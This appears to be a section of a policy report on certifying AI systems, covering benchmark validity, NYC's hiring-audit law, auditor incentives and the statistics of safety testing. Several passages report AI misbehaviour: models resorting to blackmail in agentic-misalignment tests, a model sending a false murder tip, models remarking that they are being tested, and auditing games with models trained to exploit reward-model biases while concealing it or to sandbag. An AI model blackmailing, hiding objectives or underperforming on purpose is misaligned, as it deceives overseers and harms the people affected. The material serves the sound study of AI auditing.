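A standard could also set a pass mark on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. That would be a requirement on behaviour, as in a crash test, but its value depends on the benchmark's construct validity, or whether it measures what its name suggests. Suppose a benchmark called "Privacy" consists of multiple-choice questions about data protection law. The bank's chatbot could answer every question correctly and still tell one customer another's balance.

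Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The articles came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators concluded. They found weaknesses in almost all of them:

- 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often had targets such as "harmlessness", on which people disagree.
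- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 17% chose at least some of their test items at random from a defined range of tasks.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a model may pass or fail because of chance.
- 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These figures cover research benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8% of the articles concerned alignment, so the exact percentages may differ for safety tests. Agreement between two reviewers of the same article was also moderate. Regulators should still check a published benchmark for these problems before making it a requirement. A researcher comparing two models can tolerate a rough measure more easily than a buyer who relies on the score and checks nothing else.

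One way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two patterns to look for. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should give distinguishable results (discriminant validity). If the models that do well on a "safety" test are the same ones that do well on mathematics and general knowledge, the test may be measuring general ability.

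*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary capability tests into a single measure of general capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A company may therefore be tempted to present a more capable model as a safety improvement, the practice the title refers to.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may be better at keeping a customer's details private. But if a certificate required a passing score on that benchmark, newer models would pass almost automatically, and developers would have little reason to do extra safety work. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would not correlate with capability either.

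A perfect score on a safety evaluation can imply little about a model's behaviour outside the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on an evaluation of "agentic misalignment", in which a model working as an agent faces fictional ethical dilemmas. The score means that the models never resorted to blackmail in the test, which one earlier model did up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 also sent the false murder tip. These results are compatible because refusing to blackmail an engineer is different from recognising that a police form is real. But a buyer who saw only the evaluation's name and the perfect score could easily have expected better behaviour on the web.

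In the system card it published with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to give full results for an expanded version of the test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

Making a benchmark compulsory could also make it less valid, because providers would have a reason to train for it. Anthropic found that training on scenarios very similar to the test could reduce blackmail significantly without improving the results of a broader assessment. A model trained instead to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas improved as much on the test with 28 times less data, and did better on the broader assessment. A provider could pass the test using either method, even though the second is more likely to help in actual use. It is therefore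 sensible to keep some tests secret and change them regularly. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming.

The most direct way to check a safety benchmark would be to see whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents, as Teoh and Lund did with side-impact ratings and driver deaths. Researchers would need to know how many incidents each version of a model caused and how many conversations or tasks it handled. They would also have to allow for differences in use, since a model that fills in web forms has more opportunities to submit a false one than a model that only answers questions. Databases built from press reports sometimes identify the version but rarely show how much people used it, so developers would have to supply those figures. A single false tip from a model with a perfect score suggests that the test's scope may be too narrow,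 but it cannot show whether safety scores generally predict incidents.

### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City has already tried making an AI audit compulsory. The City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, provide certain notices.

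The audit has to report impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The ratios cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a low one, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level.

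The calculation is easy to check, but it omits age and disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting the required figures for sex and race. The ratio also does not show whether the tool chooses suitable people, since software that picks candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

Averaging across employers can also hide discrimination, and the city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers in some circumstances. Suppose the same tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men at one company, and 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men at another. Each company has a ratio of 0.6 for the less selected sex, but the combined data gives a ratio of 1 because the tool selects 80 of 200 people of each sex.

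Few employers have published audits. In the first months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (less than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors is exempt. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the other employers broke the law, a situation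 that the study's title calls "null compliance". The study also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies.

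The city had also relied heavily on complaints but received only two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other problems, including incomplete complaint records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits, and report that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In May 2026 a council member proposed an office within the agency to take complaints about AI, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

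There is still a good case for a narrow duty like this one. If a law required hiring software to be "fair", employers with good lawyers could spend years disputing what fairness means for each tool. An inspector can check relatively quickly whether an employer has published an audit from the past year with the required ratios. Partly because the duty was so specific, the Comptroller's auditors could apply it to the same companies the city had reviewed and show that the city had missed cases. A narrow duty also produces figures that researchers can compare across employers, and legislators can extend it to age or disability later.

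The New York law defined the measurement precisely but was vague about who had to make it. Employers largely decided for themselves whether they were covered, and they did not have to publish the decision. To fix this without broadening the audit, the city could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Anyone could then see a missing statement, which would be a violation.

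That would improve compliance, but the audit would still miss discrimination against the applicant over 50. Discrimination law already covers her in principle, though she may struggle to prove her case without data about the tool. The narrow audit therefore works best alongside a broad duty not to discriminate, as long as employers cannot use a good impact ratio for sex and race as a defence against complaints about age.

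## Checking the assessor: missed defects and conflicts of interest

A serious defect can survive an assessment because the assessor fails to find it, or because the assessor has a reason not to look hard or not to report it. Better tools and training can help with the first problem, but they don't remove the incentive to stay quiet when reporting a defect would lose the assessor customers. A bank relying on the certificate can't tell which problem occurred, because it sees a pass in both cases.

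### How often expert assessors agree

To make WCAG 2.0 reliably testable, W3C set a target that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators should agree on whether a page meets a criterion. In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010) had 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex web pages. The experts fell short of 80% agreement on about half of the criteria. They missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms. The non-experts missed 49% of the true problems, and 42% of their reports were false alarms.

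The same researchers repeated the exercise with 25 experienced evaluators in *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (2012). Agreement averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%. This is weaker than it sounds, because when evaluators can only choose pass or fail, at least 50% of them will always give the same verdict.

A second assessor helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If two experts each find 68% of the problems and their misses are independent, together they should find

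1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90

In the 2012 study, two experienced evaluators working separately found at most 76% of the problems between them. This suggests that experts tend to overlook the same problems, although the 68% figure for a single expert comes from the earlier study. Novices seem to overlap less in what they miss. One novice found 55% of the problems and two found 78%, close to the 80% expected if their misses were independent. However, almost half of what the two novices reported was wrong.

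Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper suggested in a blog post on the study that discussion between evaluators might raise agreement. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* with 20 novices, who assessed a page alone and then revised their assessments in random pairs. Agreement with the majority view rose by about 10%, and the share of true problems found rose by 8%. But the pairs still missed 35% of the problems, while in the earlier study the combined lists of two novices who had not discussed the page missed 22%. This is probably because two people who have to agree on one list drop some real problems that only one of them noticed.

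A certifier that uses two assessors should therefore collect both lists before the assessors talk, and investigate everything on either list. The choice of method also affects how many defects are missed. *The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods* reports that three experts together could find all the problems with a different method, the "barrier walkthrough". In this method, evaluators look for barriers that affect particular groups of users.

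### What a pass is worth

Suppose the bank's chatbot has five serious defects, and the assessor has a 68% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all five is

0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

At least one defect will therefore remain in about 85% of such assessments, even if the supplier repairs everything on the assessor's list. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, the assessor would need about a 98% chance of finding each one. The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but they may not be. For example, if all five defects appear only in Spanish conversations, an assessor may find them all by testing in Spanish but will otherwise find none.

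The bank usually has a different question, which is how likely a chatbot is to have a serious defect after it has passed. That depends on how common defects were beforehand. Suppose that 30% of chatbots have a serious defect, that the assessor fails 68% of these, and that the assessor correctly passes 90% of the sound ones (a figure known as specificity). Among the chatbots that pass, the share with a serious defect is

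(0.30 × 0.32) / (0.30 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.13

The pass has lowered the bank's estimate of the chance of a serious defect from 30% to 13%, but about one certified chatbot in eight still has one. A fail is not conclusive either, because about a quarter of the chatbots that fail are sound.

The 30% and the 90% are assumptions, and the 68% comes from web pages rather than chatbots. The specificity cannot be calculated from the accessibility studies, because their 20% of false alarms is, as Power and colleagues describe it, a share of the problems that experts reported, whereas specificity is a share of the sound items that the experts examined. To measure its own specificity, a certifier has to give its assessors some products without defects.

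### Planted defects

Researchers can calculate how many problems an expert missed only if they know how many there were. Brajnik and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation assumes the correct answers are already known. Researchers can get a list of known defects by planting them.

*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes a test of ten automated accessibility checkers by the UK's Government Digital Service. Its accessibility team put 143 barriers of 19 kinds on a page and ran each tool on it. The best tool found 41% of the barriers, counting those for which it only told the user to check something by hand. Without those prompts, the best result was 37%. A popular tool from Google found 17%. Every tool missed the same 42 barriers (29%), including links that differed from the surrounding text only in colour.

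Some accessibility barriers are hard to detect automatically because they depend on meaning. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an image with the description "red, white, and blue bird". A program can confirm that the description exists, but a person has to notice that the image is the American Airlines logo.

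Two specialists criticised the test page in the comments. Wilco Fiers, who was helping to lead W3C's work on accessibility testing, said the page was completely unrealistic and unlike anything the tools were designed for. Steve Green, by contrast, thought the page made the tools look too good because it had no date pickers or custom form controls, which he said cause many of the most serious failures on real sites. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how the tools perform on ordinary websites. They also do not account for false alarms, so a tool that flagged everything on the page would have scored 100%.

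### Hidden flaws in AI models

AI researchers run a similar test, called an auditing game. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the best-known example, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The reward model in this game had known biases. The first team trained the language model to exploit these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

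Four teams then audited the model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three talked with the model, examined its internal workings with specialized tools, and searched its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed had neither these samples nor access to the model's internals. It could only send the model messages, so we can't tell from this result how much each kind of access contributed. The result is still a good reason to ask what an auditor had access to before relying on a clean report.

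Four teams are too few to treat three successes as a 75% detection rate. The true rate for this one flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and other flaws may be much easier or harder to find. Auditors in a game also have good reason to suspect a flaw, which may make them more persistent than auditors on a routine job.

Automated auditors can repeat the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent given the same flawed model identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Models have improved a great deal since July 2025, so today's agents would probably do better, but the method still works for measuring them.

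In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) added honest models to the auditing game. Some of the five models had been trained to sandbag, or perform worse than they could, and the auditors could not reliably tell which. A small amount of extra training consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore have wrongly accused some honest models, and a game without honest models would not have revealed this error.

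An accreditation body could use such games to examine AI assessors before approving them. Twenty planted flaws would be enough to separate good assessors from poor ones. If misses are independent, an assessor who finds half of all flaws has about a 2% chance of finding 15 or more of the 20, while one who finds 90% has about a 99% chance. The body would also need to include models without flaws, and to keep changing the planted flaws so that assessors don't learn what to look for. A good score would still be evidence only of an assessor's ability to find flaws like the planted ones.

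### Scanners that certified a flawed shop

An assessor that knows it is being examined will report everything it finds. To learn whether it does the same for a paying customer, somebody has to pose as one. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) posed as customers of scanning services that check online shops. Businesses that handle payment cards have to meet the industry's security standard, and most online shops show that they do by filling in a questionnaire and having a quarterly remote scan. Only the larger ones need an on-site audit.

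The researchers built an online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six commercial services. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to, and they repeated this until the service certified the shop. All six certified it with flaws remaining.

| Service | Approved by the industry's council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Detected but not repaired |
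|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

The last column distinguishes failing to detect a flaw from certifying the shop despite detecting it. Service 2 had not detected any of the seven flaws that remained, so its problem was ability. Services 1 and 4 had detected seven of the 18 that remained and issued the certificate anyway. The industry's rules allow a shop to leave three of the 29 flaws unrepaired, so at least four of those seven should have prevented certification. For example, all six services noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but only two demanded a repair, although the scanning guidelines call for an automatic failure. None of them noticed that the shop sent login details without encryption.

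Services 1 and 4 share a row because service 4 used service 1's scanning infrastructure. One cost $2,995 a year and the other $495. A shop that paid for both would have received the same assessment twice. A buyer with two certificates for a product should therefore ask whether the assessors used the same tests.

The study cannot show why the scanning services let known flaws through. They may have judged the flaws less serious than they are rated in the guidelines, or they may have been careless. But Rahaman and colleagues note that a lenient service might earn more, because shops that keep failing will go elsewhere. The industry's security council examines services before approving them, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing its test sites to stop services from gaming the examination. It also warns or removes services after complaints from their customers. But a shop that passed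 too easily has little reason to complain, so complaints are more likely to expose a service that is too strict.

Leniency reduces the value of a pass, just as poor detection does. Suppose the assessor of the bank's chatbot still finds 68% of serious defects but reports only half of those. The effective detection rate is then 34%, and the chance that a certified chatbot has a serious defect rises from 13% to 24%. Without any assessment, the chance is 30%.

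### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its water and air. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

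Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit system hardly worked. They sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

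The price of an audit was another warning sign. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported. A buyer of an AI certificate can likewise ask what the assessment cost and how many days of testing that could have paid for.

The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed under the old system, and the others received a package of four changes:

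- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The firms clearly knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the factory no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check the result.

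This trial is more useful than a study of reports alone because it also found that pollution fell. About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group contributed a lot to the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

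The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest factories, many of which remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's tendency to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme cases. A study that measured only whether factories complied would have missed most of the benefit.

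Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. The parts probably also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks or a central fund.

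### Breast implants that nobody tested

An assessor can also examine everything its procedure requires and still miss a defect. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality system and audited it for years. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

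According to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The claimant, a German woman who had received PIP implants, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone.

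The court held that EU law did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A fraudulent manufacturer could therefore avoid these checks as long as it hid the evidence well. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

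TÜV Rheinland was paid by the company it assessed, but the case does not show that it ignored the fraud to keep a customer. It was checking procedures and documents, while the fraud was in the product. An AI supplier could similarly deceive an assessor by submitting one model, with an accurate technical file, and running a cheaper one for customers. To catch this, the assessor could send unannounced test messages through the ordinary customer interface and compare the replies with the certified model's. It could also check whether the supplier's computing bills are plausible for the model it says it runs.

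### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Garcia and Siegel Singh, argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the developers or by outside assessors whom the developers select. This slightly overstates the case, because government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. But letting developers select their own commercial assessors is essentially the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. It also exists in the EU, where a provider that needs an outside assessment under Annex VII can normally choose its notified body and pays for the work.

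An auditor with its own funding still depends on the developer for permission to examine an unreleased model or its training data. If the auditor publishes harsh findings, the developer can invite a different auditor next time. An auditor's independence is therefore more convincing if a law or contract guarantees its access in advance.

The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to audits. This would provide two parts of the Gujarat reform, neutral assignment and central payment. Re-checks are not among the memo's four main recommendations, although the government oversight it calls for could include them. The EU's new arrangement for some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model is only a partial reform, because the provider still pays the notified body.

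The fees in the memo's plan would be voluntary, which could limit the plan's effect. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and its customers may not notice. Participation would be more informative if large buyers such as the bank refused to consider products from outside the scheme.

Randomly assigning auditors is also harder for AI than for factories. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure the same list of pollutants, whereas an auditor who is good at finding security flaws may know little about medical advice. A clearinghouse could choose at random among the auditors qualified for a particular job, but some fields may have only one or two. The clearinghouse would then have to rely more on re-checks.

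Re-checks should be easier for AI than they were in Gujarat, because a clearinghouse can keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. Suppose an auditor reports one leak in 5,000 conversations with the bank's chatbot, and a second team runs the same test on the same version and finds 40. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the clearinghouse could then investigate the auditor as well as the chatbot.

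Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because factories had reason to fear the results. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. If an AI developer can sell a product despite a bad report, making auditors more honest will give buyers better information but may do little to change the product.

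## Testing behaviour directly: how many trials support what claim

A competent and honest assessor still has to decide how many conversations to run with the bank's chatbot, and what the bank may conclude if nothing goes wrong. A few hundred conversations without a failure make a failure rate of 1 in 100 implausible. It takes hundreds of thousands to make a rate of 1 in 100,000 implausible, and no amount of testing can support some claims.

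### Writing the test plan

The assessor should settle five things before the first trial, since it is tempting to adjust them once the results are in. For the bank's chatbot, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The chatbot does not reveal one customer's account details to anyone else |
| Population of uses | Customers' conversations with the current version, in every language the bank supports |
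| Tolerable rate | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations |
| Sampling method | Conversations drawn at random from last quarter's logs and replayed with invented accounts |
| Scoring rule | Any reply containing another customer's name, balance, transactions or account number is a failure, even if the chatbot then retracts it |

The bank has to decide what leak rate is tolerable by judging the harm leaks would cause, because statistics cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. At 10 million conversations a day, even a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows almost 100 leaks daily.

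The scoring rule also has to allow for the randomness in a chatbot's replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under different random settings. The verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time, so the paper recommends at least three replies per prompt.

The bank, however, should count every failed reply rather than take a majority verdict. If the chatbot leaks in 8 of 20 replies to a message, the majority verdict is "safe", even though about 40% of the customers who send that message will see a leak. To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank usually learns more from a new conversation than from another reply to an old one, because replies to the same message tend to fail together.

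### What a clean run proves

Suppose that each conversation has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, the assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean conversations, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the assessor needs about 300,000 clean conversations.

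95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the chatbot has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how common low failure rates are among such chatbots. A certificate should state the confidence level as well as the limit, since a lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents in simulations, calculates that 45 trials without a failure are enough for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it would take 59.

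Many published safety tests are too small to support strong claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of harmful prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result on it rules out only rates of harmful output above 1 in 701. AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520, and a model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect result on it. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to support a weaker claim, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes only 299 prompts.

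A test plan that allows no failures can also reject good systems. Suppose that the bank tolerates 1 leak in 1,000 conversations and the chatbot leaks once in 10,000. In 3,000 conversations, the chatbot still has a 26% chance of leaking at least once and failing the test. The assessor could instead roughly double the number of conversations to 6,300 and allow up to two leaks. A chatbot that leaks once in 1,000 conversations would still pass only 5% of the time, but the good one would now fail only 3% of the time.

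The assessor has to choose the number of trials and the allowed failures in advance. If a supplier may repeat a failed test until it gets a clean run, a chatbot that leaks once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials the first time, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A report of a clean run should therefore include the number of earlier runs. Retesting is legitimate after a real repair, but the repaired chatbot is a new version, so its trial count has to start from zero.

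### Related prompts

The formula assumes independent trials, but safety tests often break this assumption. Testers may write a template such as "My ___ asked me to check their balance" and fill the gap with "husband", "mother" and 28 other words. If one of these messages gets past the chatbot, the others probably will too.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more likely to fail together than unrelated messages, and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. With m variants per template, n trials are worth about

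n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 3,000 trials from 100 templates of 30 variants, with a correlation of 0.2, that gives

3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 441

The upper limit is then about 0.68% instead of 0.1%. This is approximate, because the exact limit depends on how failures cluster within each template. Using more templates with fewer variants each would make better use of a fixed budget. At the same correlation, 1,000 templates with three variants each would be equivalent to about 2,143 independent trials.

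If no conversation failed, the assessor cannot estimate the correlation ρ from the results, because they don't show whether failures would have come in groups. The assessor can estimate ρ from an earlier version of the chatbot that did fail, although the new version may behave differently. Without such data, the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the 100 templates, which gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

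### Imperfect scoring

Nobody will read 300,000 conversations carefully, so the assessor will probably use another AI model as a grader. If the grader catches 90% of leaks, the rate of detected leaks is 0.9p. A run without any detected leaks then gives a limit of

3 / (0.9n)

For 3,000 independent trials, this raises the limit only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.11%. A grader that catches half of the leaks raises it to 0.20%.

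The catch rate is itself an estimate. If an assessor plants 100 leaks in old transcripts and the grader finds 90, the grader's true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. A larger danger is that planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones. A grader may find every account number but miss a reply such as "your neighbour can afford it". The formula will then give a reassuring limit that does not apply to leaks like that.

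A grader that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in a run of 300,000. People have to check these, and after dismissing hundreds of them, they may dismiss a real leak too.

### Unrepresentative samples

The limit applies only to the population that the assessor sampled. If the tests leave out 5% of real conversations, the chatbot could in principle fail in all of them. A clean run of 3,000 conversations from the other 95% then gives an overall limit of

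0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

That worst case is usually far too pessimistic, but only other evidence, such as knowledge of how the chatbot handles similar conversations, can justify a lower figure. Running more trials drawn from the same 95% won't help, because the limit can never fall below 5%. A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem even when the test messages match real use.

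W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) gives web accessibility evaluators a procedure for finding what their sample left out. They begin with a structured sample that includes the common pages, the essential functions and every type of content. They then add random pages equal to 10% of that sample, so a structured sample of 80 pages gets 8 more. If the random pages contain a new type of content or a new kind of problem, the structured sample was not representative, and the evaluators have to extend it and compare again.

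The same combination would suit the chatbot. A structured sample can concentrate on situations where leaks are likely or especially harmful, such as joint accounts, divorces and customers who have died. A random sample from the logs picks up situations the assessor did not think of. The assessor needs to report the two results separately, because the structured sample deliberately over-represents difficult cases and so does not give the failure rate in ordinary use.

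Eight random pages are a weak check, though. If none of them shows anything new, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 31%, so almost a third of the site's pages could still contain something the structured sample missed. According to a summary of *Optimising the Website Accessibility Conformance Evaluation Methodology* (Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues, 2022), the previous version of W3C's method relied on choosing pages subjectively, and the paper proposed a more statistical approach. W3C warns that evaluating a sample does not justify claiming that the whole website conforms. Someone assessing an AI system should base the size of the random sample on the failure rate being claimed, instead of using a fixed 10%.

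The corrections add up. Take the 3,000 related prompts, worth 441 independent trials, with a grader that catches 90% of leaks and a sample that misses 1% of real use. The upper limit is now

0.99 × 3 / (0.9 × 441) + 0.01 ≈ 1.7%

An assessor who ignored all three problems would have reported a limit of 0.1%.

### Software that nobody could test for long enough

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run on average for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

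Finding and repairing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Testers can plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extrapolate to the rate they need, but testing finds the frequent bugs first, so each remaining bug takes longer to appear. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the curve reached the required rate, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

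Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer should expect after watching software run without failure for a time t₀, if the observer had no earlier opinion about its failure rate. On their assumptions, the probability that it also runs without failure for a further time t is

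t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. By the same formula, a chatbot that completes 300,000 test conversations without a failure has only about a 3% chance of completing its first 10 million conversations after release without one.

An observer who starts with good reasons to expect few failures can do better, but such reasons are hard to find. A supplier might point out that all ten of its earlier products, built by the same process, were reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that the eleventh then has an 11/12, or 92%, chance of being reliable enough, if the observer again starts from no opinion. Ten successes are therefore far too few to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

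Another shortcut, multiplying the failure rates of two protections, works only if their failures are unrelated. If the chatbot attempts a leak once in 1,000 conversations and a filter misses 1 leak in 1,000, the combined rate would then be 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A message in an unusual mixture of languages may likewise confuse both the chatbot and the filter. The supplier therefore has to test the two together, which again requires the full number of trials.

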